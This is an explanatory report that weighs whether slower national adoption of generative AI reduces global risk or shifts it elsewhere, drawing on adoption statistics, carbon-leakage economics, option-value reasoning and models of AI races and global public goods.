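# Does slower national adoption of generative AI reduce global risk or move it elsewhere?

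## What cautious adoption means and how AI risk crosses borders

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to instructions. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made it familiar, and countries have since adopted it at different speeds. Japan is the usual example of a slow adopter. Some people think slow adoption is prudent and makes the whole world a little safer. Others argue that the risk moves elsewhere, or that the slow country never had any control over it. Judging these views requires defining "adoption", "caution" and "risk", because each term covers several different things.

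Experts from over 30 countries and international bodies advised on *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). It uses the wider term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform many kinds of task. Most generative AI is of this type, since the same model can draft a letter, translate it and write the program that sends it. The model is the trained core of the product, a large network whose numerical "weights" change as it is trained on huge quantities of text, images or sound. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few countries have one.

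A country's adoption rate is the share of its people, workers or firms that use generative AI, and interpreting it requires knowing how it was measured. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), for example, counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once during the period. It bases this estimate on usage data from Microsoft's own software rather than surveys, and adjusts for device market share, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the series leaves out AI built into other software. Someone who uses AI only through a word processor may therefore not be counted.

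Depth of adoption is how far AI has changed the work, from occasional individual use to processes an organisation has rebuilt around it. Depth and rate can change separately. By Microsoft's count, the share of users worldwide rose from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026, an increase of less than a fifth. Over roughly the same months, monthly code contributions on the software platform GitHub involving AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input) rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million.

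A slower adopter is a country whose adoption rate is below that of comparable economies, whatever the reason. Adoption is cautious only when people deliberately limit or delay their use because of the risk. A country can be slow without being cautious, for instance because the software works poorly in its language.

### Use, safeguards and frontier-building

People who call a country "cautious" about AI tend to conflate how quickly it adopts AI, what safeguards it puts around that use, and what part it plays in building frontier models. These three vary independently.

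Building frontier models is the easiest to separate from use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimate of how many months each country's best model trailed the leader. The table lists some of those lags with Microsoft's adoption rates for April to June 2026. The rates come from news summaries: RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026) for the United Arab Emirates, Rakt's *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA* (2026) for France, and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) for the rest.

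| Country | Share of people aged 15–64 who used generative AI, April–June 2026 | Lag of the country's best model behind the frontier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | no model in the top 200 |
| Singapore | 64.3% | no model in the top 200 |
| France | 49.6% | 7.0 months |
| South Korea | 40.6% | 5.9 months |
| United States | 33.0% | 0 months |
| Japan | 24.7% | no model in the top 200 |

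The two countries that use generative AI most have no models near the frontier, while the United States, which leads the frontier, ranks 21st in use. It ranked 24th at the end of 2025, when Microsoft (2026) concluded that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad adoption. Japan is low in both, so building less does not always go with using more. The top-200 test is generous, since Israel passes it with a model almost a year behind, a long time in this field. A stricter definition of "frontier" would shrink the list of builders towards the United States alone.

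Safeguards are the rules, reviews, monitoring and technical limits that an organisation applies to its use of AI. A country's laws are a rough guide to its safeguards, and their strictness doesn't track either column of the table. France, where half the working-age population uses generative AI, falls under the EU's AI Act. The United States, where a third does, has much less regulation. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes US oversight of AI as limited to non-existent. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments can regulate AI models in use, does list a Californian framework, SB 53, and a presidential order, though Washington has since revoked the order. China builds models close to the frontier and has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the idea of a Chinese "wild west" largely a myth.

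A bank or hospital can be more or less cautious than the law requires. An office where three employees paste client files into a free chatbot has a low adoption rate and very poor safeguards, while a competitor might use AI in every department and check all of the output.

### Three kinds of risk

Risk from local use is harm that occurs where people use AI and grows as they use it more. Bengio and colleagues list fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems. Suppose a city office in Osaka has a chatbot draft its letters about housing benefit, one letter gives the wrong deadline, and a family loses a month's support. That mistake would not have happened if the office had written its own letters, but clerks also get deadlines wrong, so a fair count of the harm from AI subtracts the errors that people would have made without it.

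Risk from abroad comes from AI built or used in another country. For example, a foreign fraud ring could use a model to write flawless Japanese and persuade a pensioner in Nagoya who has never used a chatbot to transfer her savings to it. Bengio and colleagues find that such misuse is well documented in scams, in blackmail, and in cyberattacks by criminal and state-associated groups, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted crime is. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), on cross-border liability for AI, adds that countries with weak rules or little technical capacity can unintentionally become sources of such harm.

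Frontier risk is harm from building or releasing the most capable models, and it can affect every country. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If those safeguards failed and someone caused an epidemic, using little AI would not protect a country from it.

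Using less AI directly lowers only the risk from a country's own use. The office in Osaka can stop using chatbots, but the pensioner's exposure depends on fraudsters, who will carry on regardless. Low use might even leave her less protected if her bank also does without AI tools for spotting fraud. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Frontier risk depends on what a handful of developers build, which a slower adopter can affect only indirectly, by buying less from them.

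*Beyond Training* explains that a domestic regulator has direct authority over deployers and users inside its territory but none over those outside it, and can bind foreign providers only when they sell into the territory or operate there. A country that hosts a frontier developer can also regulate how that developer builds models, without changing how many of its citizens use them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which covers British policy, likewise separates rules on particular uses of AI from rules on frontier models. It warns that strict, broad rules in the UK might deny people there the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk, and that doing nothing would leave them exposed to harm with few tools to defend themselves.

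### The leakage ratio

Risk relocation is a fall in risk in one place matched by a rise in another. Climate economists have studied a similar problem for more than thirty years. If one group of countries makes it expensive to emit carbon dioxide, some steelmaking may move to countries that do not, and the emissions move with it. Felder and Rutherford (1993), in *Unilateral CO2 Reductions and Carbon Leakage*, simulated six world regions from 1990 to 2100 in ten-year steps, with only the rich countries of the OECD cutting emissions. In the simulation, global emissions fell by less than the OECD's cut. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action divided by the reduction inside them.

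The leakage ratio for AI puts expected harm in place of emissions:

leakage ratio = rise in expected harm elsewhere ÷ fall in expected harm at home

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, caution cuts expected harm at home by 10 units and raises it elsewhere by 4. The ratio of the rise elsewhere to the fall at home is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, and worldwide expected harm falls by 10 − 4 = 6 units. In general, the worldwide fall equals the fall at home multiplied by one minus the ratio. If expected harm elsewhere rises by 10 instead, the ratio is 1 and the risk has only moved. If it rises by 13, the ratio is 1.3 and worldwide expected harm rises by 3 units, even though statistics in the cautious country would still show an improvement of 10.

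The ratio counts only harm that the caution causes. If the fraud ring would have robbed the pensioner in Nagoya anyway, her loss is harm that Japan's low use of AI failed to prevent, not leakage. People who doubt the value of slow adoption often conflate the claim that it moves risk with the claim that it leaves risk unchanged, but the two need different evidence. The ratio also does not measure scale. A fall of 0.1 at home and a rise of 0.04 elsewhere again give 0.4, although the world gains almost nothing. If low use prevents no harm at home, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined.

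*Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law* (Pirlot, 2024) sets out two main channels through which carbon leaks. When some countries burn less fuel, its world price falls and other countries burn more. When climate rules raise costs, polluting firms move away or foreign competitors expand. Both channels have plausible counterparts in AI. Computing time that Japanese firms do not buy could go to someone else at a lower price. Firms could also shift their AI work to places with looser rules or lower taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of this for taxes on data centres, and Bornstein and Bedi make a similar point. This second channel is probably weaker for slow use than for strict rules, because a tax on data centres gives a company a reason to move its computers, while low chatbot use among the population does not.

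Leakage can also be negative. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) describe in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* how a carbon price encourages cleaner technology, which firms outside the scheme then adopt, so emissions fall on both sides of the border. For AI, a cautious country's hospitals might develop a good way to check AI-written medical notes, and hospitals elsewhere might copy it. If that lowered harm elsewhere by 1 unit, the ratio in the worked case would be −0.1 and global harm would fall by 11 units.

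Most estimates for carbon are well below 100%. Two of the modelling studies of the Kyoto Protocol that the IPCC (2007) reviewed gave ranges of 5–15% and 6–17%. A third gave 25–130%, because Babiker assumed that heavy industry has increasing returns to scale and that buyers do not care where their steel comes from. Chen and colleagues pooled 25 modelling studies and found rates from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. For trade in manufactured goods, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 3% and an average of 14%.

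None of these numbers transfers to AI, but the pattern of leakage shrinking as more countries join in might. Chen and colleagues cite a calculation by Paroussos and colleagues in which leakage through the competitiveness channel drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts. The leakage ratio for AI could likewise be quite different if a dozen countries adopt slowly rather than one.

### Where the comparison with carbon fails

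As Pirlot notes, a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so tonnes emitted at home and abroad can go into one fraction. AI harms have no common unit. To add up a leaked medical record, a stolen pension and a one-in-a-million chance of an engineered epidemic, someone must first decide how many leaked records are as bad as an epidemic, and people will decide that differently. Even counting harms of one type is hard because, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* observes, very large models can generate diffuse harms that nobody can trace to a single deployment.

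The 10 and the 4 in the worked case are illustrative, not estimates. Economists can measure carbon emissions in tonnes, yet their models still put leakage anywhere from below zero to above 100%, so a precise figure for AI is unrealistic. The ratio is useful for keeping track of which harms fell and which rose. Anyone who thinks caution helps has to identify which harm fell, and anyone who thinks it only moves risk has to show which harm rose and how caution caused the increase.

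Some AI harms are also irreversible. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, but a country that emits an extra tonne one year can emit a tonne less the next. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that users can remove these models' safeguards more easily. Expected harm does not capture this difference. A certain loss of 4 units through petty fraud and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 4,000-unit catastrophe both count as 4. If the catastrophe is in the numerator, a ratio of 0.4 might be a bad trade.

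The effect of slower adoption on global risk therefore depends on whether low use reflects caution, whether it prevents harm at home, and whether it slows frontier developers or pushes risk onto other countries. It also matters what the slower country gives up in the meantime, which could include productivity, independence from foreign models, and influence over international rules.

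## The case that slower adoption makes the world safer

People who favour slow adoption think that nobody yet knows how much harm generative AI will do, that some of the harm would be permanent, and that a country which adopts it slowly will have less to undo if the harm proves serious. They can hold this view without thinking that generative AI is a bad technology. Economists developed this reasoning in the 1970s when studying whether to build on wilderness, and two economists at MIT have since applied it to generative AI.

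### What waiting is worth

Suppose a country is deciding whether to use an AI system over the next two years. The system has an 80% chance of being sound, and would then yield 10 units of benefit a year. It has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause an irreversible loss of 60 units to a country that adopts it. These numbers are invented and undiscounted.

| Choice | If the system is sound (0.8) | If it is flawed (0.2) | Expected value |
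|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | +20 | −60 | 4 |
| Wait a year, learn from others, adopt only if sound | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, adopt anyway | +10 | −60 | −4 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A country that had to make a final decision today should adopt the system, because the expected value is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4. Waiting is better if other countries use the system in the meantime and find out whether it is sound. The country then adopts only if it is, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting gives up a year of benefit, worth 8 on average, but avoids an expected loss of 12.

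*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea behind this, which economists call quasi-option value. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines it as the value of waiting with the new information minus the value of waiting without it. In the example, that is 8 − 0 = 8, because a country that waits and learns nothing does best to stay out. Fisher and Hanemann wrote partly to clear up a confusion between quasi-option value and the net advantage of waiting over adopting now, which here is 8 − 4 = 4. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the net advantage can be. If the system had a 0.9 probability of being sound, adopting now would be worth 12 and waiting only 9, so the country should adopt now despite the risk of a permanent loss.

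Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about companies in a 1994 book. They argued that a firm that cannot recover the cost of an investment often does better to wait, even when the project looks profitable. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how their option value relates to the older one. Both require a decision that is hard to reverse, and the OECD adds that there must also be uncertainty and a chance to learn more. If the decision in the example were easy to reverse, adopting now would be better than waiting. If the flawed system costs 30 a year and the country can switch it off after the first year, adopting now is worth 2 in the first year and 8 in the second, for a total of 10, compared with 8 from waiting.

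### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each of many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and only some can switch back to the old one. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning.

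They also assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, since a model that writes better produces more convincing disinformation. They assume, too, that the probability and timing of a disaster do not depend on how many sectors have adopted. So in their model, slow adoption reduces the number of sectors exposed when a disaster happens but does nothing to prevent one.

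Learning enters through the passage of time. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so each year without one is mild evidence that none is coming. Writing μ for the probability that there will be a disaster, given that none has happened yet, Bayes' rule gives

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In their numerical illustration, μ starts at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 0.05. μ then falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

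A planner who acts for the whole of society switches a sector to the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × lifetime loss if the sector is stuck,

where η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. At first the new technology is barely better than the old one and μ is high, so no sector passes. As the technology improves and μ falls, the least dangerous sectors pass first and the most dangerous last, which is why the best path is gradual. It also tends to start slowly and then speed up. Expected damage is proportional to μ, so halving μ roughly doubles the damage that a sector can threaten and still be worth switching.

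In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. With the same numbers, the adoption rule implies that adoption starts around year 18 in the first case and year 9 in the second. A faster-improving technology should therefore be adopted sooner in harmless sectors and later in dangerous ones.

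The paper's most surprising result is that faster improvement in the technology makes slower adoption optimal. This is partly because potential damage grows with capability, so a mistake does more harm. Also, when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay now loses little of it. But the result depends on damage growing with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) held damage constant in their *Online Appendix*, optimal adoption became much quicker, and faster improvement brought it forward.

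The right assumption probably depends on the harm. Better models make fraud and disinformation more effective, so the damage from these plausibly grows. A wrong deadline in a letter about housing benefit does as much damage whichever model wrote it, and better models may make fewer such mistakes. The case for going slowly is therefore stronger for misuse than for ordinary error. Nobody has measured the inputs behind the 40 and 60 years, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain those inputs are, so the figures are not forecasts.

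### Why firms adopt too fast, and which sectors should wait

A company deciding whether to adopt follows the same rule as the planner but counts only the damage it would suffer itself. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for a social media platform. In one illustration, they assume that a company suffers the square root of the damage to society, so if a disaster would do damage worth four times a sector's output, the company counts only twice the output. With the slower-improving technology, the company then switches after about 29 years, although society would be better off if it waited about 40.

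Other models give further reasons why private adoption might exceed what is good for society. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats the public's ability to check AI output as a shared good that shrinks a little each time someone lets AI do thinking they would otherwise have done themselves. It also describes an arms race in which everyone would prefer less AI use, but nobody wants to fall behind. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) reaches a similar result if AI use erodes people's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems and users care less about that capacity than society does. Even under those conditions, moderate use can benefit both users and society.

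Acemoglu and Lensman's first remedy is a tax on use, set separately for each sector to cover the expected damage that firms ignore. A government would need detailed knowledge to set these rates. A single rate for every sector is easier, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. If the sectors most dangerous to society have the least to lose themselves, they will still adopt first.

Their alternative is a "regulatory sandbox". Sectors with low potential for harm may adopt the technology freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that as long as firms ignore some of the damage, some combination of harm threshold and date always improves on leaving firms alone. They see their results as a foundation for the approach in the EU's proposed AI Act, which put stricter rules on "high risk" uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement.

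So the model does not imply that every sector should adopt AI slowly. A country whose office workers avoid chatbots while its police force hastily deploys an AI system would have a low adoption rate but would be adopting in the wrong order. A country with a fairly high rate could still follow the model closely if most of the use were in sectors where little can go wrong.

### Learning from those who go first

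In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns simply as time passes. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In the two-year example, though, the information came from countries that had adopted. If every country waits, none of them learns anything during the year. Adopting late is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the country never adopts and gets nothing, whereas adopting at the start would have been worth 4.

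A country that adopts later can therefore be safer because others took the risk first. With two identical countries, going first is worth 4 and following is worth 8, so each would rather follow. If Japanese hospitals wait until American hospitals have found the faults in AI-written medical notes, American patients bear the risk of those faults.

The follower's caution reduces risk rather than moving it, as long as the American hospitals would have adopted anyway. It adds nothing to the pioneer's expected loss of 12 and cuts the two countries' total from 24 to 12, so the leakage ratio is zero. This is close to the best result advocates of slow adoption could hope for. It requires that the harm stays where the system is in use, that pioneers report what went wrong, and that the follower learns from those reports, because otherwise it loses a year without becoming safer.

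Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) is the most direct reply to Acemoglu and Lensman. Gans calls their kind of learning "lab learning", because it needs no real-world use, and compares it with learning by doing, where the chance of discovering a harm rises with the amount of adoption. If adoption is reversible, learning by doing always strengthens the case for moving quickly, since society discovers harms sooner and can then stop. If adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects AI to do more good than harm should go more slowly than if there were nothing to learn. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise not adopt at all, may have reason to adopt a little to learn about the harms.

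Fisher and Hanemann had drawn nearly the same distinction for environmental decisions. An oil company has to drill off the Californian coast to learn whether there is oil there, but botanists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land. They thought the second kind of learning was often more relevant, but considered the question empirical. The answer seems mixed for generative AI. Testers can find a good deal of flawed code and false information before release. But Gans points out that a lab can identify only a system's direct effects, not how people change their behaviour in response to it. Until pupils have chatbots, for example, it is hard to discover whether they lose motivation when one can do their homework.

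Some later researchers look for ways to learn about a technology without full exposure to it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs testing in a controlled setting, then use the results to release or withdraw it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in a model where a firm scales up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may spread in each period that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The guarantee holds even if the regulator does not know how the firm learns or how much it stands to gain. This is probably the best formal defence of gradual adoption, because it does not depend on the lab-learning assumption that Gans attacked.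 However, it defends a pace that responds to evidence, so it does not apply to a country that adopts slowly because its managers are uninterested.

### Time for institutions to adapt

Slower adoption gives people time to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention that slower scaling also lets governments write rules and researchers develop safety measures before the technology is everywhere. A hospital that introduces AI over ten years can retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures as it goes, and regulators can learn from the first wards to use it before the rest do.

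The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known proponents of the view that AI will spread at roughly this pace whatever governments do. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from their adoption, which is the slowest of the three. In their sense, a "normal" technology can still be important, and they compare AI to electricity. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as contrasting their view with utopias and dystopias that treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Their follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes many "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic impact. Companies have to build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulation. In slides for *AI as Normal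 Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades.

If that is right, institutions will have time to adjust. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that countries should slow down. The policy advice on Narayanan's slides is "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", where resilience means defences spread across society and diffusion means the spread of AI through the economy. According to the follow-up essay, slow diffusion supports their argument about jobs, while their argument about misuse rests on resilience. They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands, which they consider brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

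Narayanan and Kapoor therefore support only part of the case for slow adoption. They argue that the ordinary difficulty of changing an organisation gives people time to prepare, but that further delay imposed by a government would add little protection from criminals, who face fewer such difficulties. Their essay is not an argument against regulating AI in use. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their reasoning does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

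The estimate of decades may also be too long, at least in some occupations. AI agents' code contributions on GitHub have surged in the past year. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that writing more code is not the same as reorganising a company, but programmers have had little time to adapt.

### Many countries instead of one planner

The main objection to Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that it assumes a single planner who bears all the damage, receives all the benefit and can hold back any sector. No government is in that position globally. International coordination would help, but Bengio and colleagues note that it can require long negotiations and leaves countries less room to experiment with their own rules. Less experimentation would limit learning, because if every country moved at the same pace, there would be no pioneers to watch.

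The strength of the objection depends on where the harm falls. If the harm stays with the adopter, as with errors in hospital notes, a national government is close to being the planner in the model, and the case for waiting survives. The case is much weaker when the harm crosses borders. Suppose the flawed system in the example does 60 units of harm to every country as soon as any country adopts it. A country that waits while its neighbour goes ahead expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. It expects 4 if it adopts as well, because waiting gives up a year of benefit without avoiding any of the harm.

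Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion about the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. Because a catastrophe would harm winner and loser alike, it cancels out when either player compares deploying with waiting, so making it worse does not slow them down. Dixit and Pindyck's advice to delay fails here because staying out does not protect a player from a rival's mistake.

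Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find nearly the opposite. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate, and both are at risk whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Both race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, the leader stops out of self-interest to let safety catch up. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about the rival. Tan's players are already in a race where the winner takes almost everything, and each expects the other to press on regardless. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning profits while they pause, can see what the other is doing and can start again at any time. Restraint gets harder in their model too if firms can hide their progress.

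Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, one leading in frontier AI and the other six months behind, catching up largely by picking up the leader's methods. The inputs come from a scenario and are not estimates. If both countries race, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27% if both pause. After the leader's solo pause, however, the follower has caught up, and the leader cannot safely keep pausing alone. A joint pause can continue, and extending it to 24 months lowers the probability to 7%.

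These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its development. If the second country also completes its development, the 24-month joint pause leaves the probability at 79%. Gan also finds that some domestic rules that lower the leader's own risk raise the global risk, because they slow the leader late in the process, when its systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, finds that when one AI company slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

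All of these models with several players are about building frontier AI, while Acemoglu and Lensman's is about using it. In the models with several players, restraint by one party can reduce a shared risk when that party is ahead and the others respond. A slower adopter such as Japan has no AI model near the frontier, so it has no lead to give up. The best argument that it makes the world safer is the more modest one from the two-year example, that it exposes fewer of its own people while others find the faults.

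## The case that slower adoption moves risk or leaves it unchanged

Critics of slow adoption make two objections. The first is that it moves risk elsewhere, because developers and engineers go where there is more work and fewer rules, and years later the slower country buys systems that other people designed. The second is that one country's pace hardly matters, because a few developers determine frontier risk and will build the same models whether or not people in that country use them.

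It is hard to argue both that slower adoption moves risk and that it leaves risk unchanged, because a country too small to affect what developers build is probably also too small to shift much risk to its neighbours. The two claims are consistent only if they apply to different risks.

### What might move abroad

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "regulatory flight" for AI developers moving their activities to places with less burdensome rules. As with taxes on data centres, strict rules cause the move, rather than low use of AI.

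Low use might still drive a start-up away if the company needed local customers to test and improve its product. Japan's Cabinet Office argues in *人工知能基本計画（案）*, the December 2025 text of the country's first Basic Plan on AI, that basic research and practical use are unusually closely linked in this field. It concludes that low use is a major obstacle to developing AI in Japan. If that is right, low use leads to fewer domestic developers and then to imported AI.

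Suppose the Osaka city office waits until 2030 and then buys a foreign chatbot whose makers never tested it on Japanese benefit rules. The office would then make some of the errors it had avoided by waiting. This would shrink the benefit of waiting, though it isn't strictly leakage, because the harm occurs at home. In the earlier example, caution cut harm at home by 10 units and raised it elsewhere by 4. If 3 of the 10 units return later, harm at home falls by only 7, the leakage ratio rises from 0.4 to about 0.57, and worldwide harm falls by 3 units instead of 6. But the chatbots on sale in 2030 might be so much better than today's that waiting prevents more errors than it delays.

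### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The second objection depends on how the efforts of different countries combine. A public good is something that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is an example, and Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI safety has many of the same features. People tend to supply too little of such goods because they can free-ride, or benefit from what others provide without contributing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free-riding among the reasons for low investment in safety.

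The standard theory assumed that the total supply was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it could also be the smallest contribution or the largest. If country i contributes xᵢ and the world gets X, the possibilities are:

- sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)
- best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of safety effort. The world gets 16 units under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. If the middle country raises its effort from 5 to 7, the sum rises to 18, but the other two results stay the same.

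The rules also change the incentive to free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that contributes less than the others lowers the result for itself too. Under the best-shot rule, every country except the largest contributor can contribute nothing without lowering the result. Hirshleifer showed that undersupply is milder than usual under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the pattern in experiments. The weakest-link result is less reassuring for AI, because a country with lax regulation may profit from attracting developers who leave stricter countries.

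The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to international problems in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* and added another type, "mutual restraint", where the good depends on countries not doing something. A post by the research group AI Impacts (2016) lists Barrett's examples: climate change for the sum, disease eradication for the weakest link, asteroid defence for the best shot and the non-use of nuclear weapons for mutual restraint. The table applies the same types to AI.

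| What the outcome depends on | AI example | Effect of slower adoption in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Errors and data leaks in everyday use | Lowers the world total by the harm it avoids |
| Weakest effort | Keeping a dangerous model out of criminals' hands | None, unless that country was the weakest link |
| Best single effort | Finding a reliable way to make AI systems safe | None, or a loss if its researchers would have found it |
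| Mutual restraint | Nobody building a system too dangerous to control | None, if the country could not build one |

The second objection is strong for frontier risk but wrong for risk from local use. If an office in Osaka sends out fewer false letters, the world has fewer of them, however small Osaka's share of global AI use. Blomquist and colleagues think most risks may originate in a handful of countries, though the consequences reach everyone. A country outside that group would do little to reduce those risks by slowing its own adoption.

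The best-shot case leaves some room for disagreement. AI Impacts expects that governments leading AI development would try seriously to solve the technical problems of safety if they were not racing, because a solution would be worth the cost even to one country acting alone. Hirshleifer's result implies that they would still spend too little, since each would consider only its own benefit. The AI Impacts post also explicitly addresses government-led development, whereas companies now make most of the decisions.

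### The race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition affects frontier risk. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

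A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the rival's AI would have been just as likely to fail. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

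s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. With a lead of Δ over the second team and enmity e, it chooses a safety level s = Δ/e, and the probability of disaster is 1 − s. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, that probability is 70%. Halving the enmity reduces it to 40%.

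In a third case, teams know their own capability but not their rivals'. The table gives the probability of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ is 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

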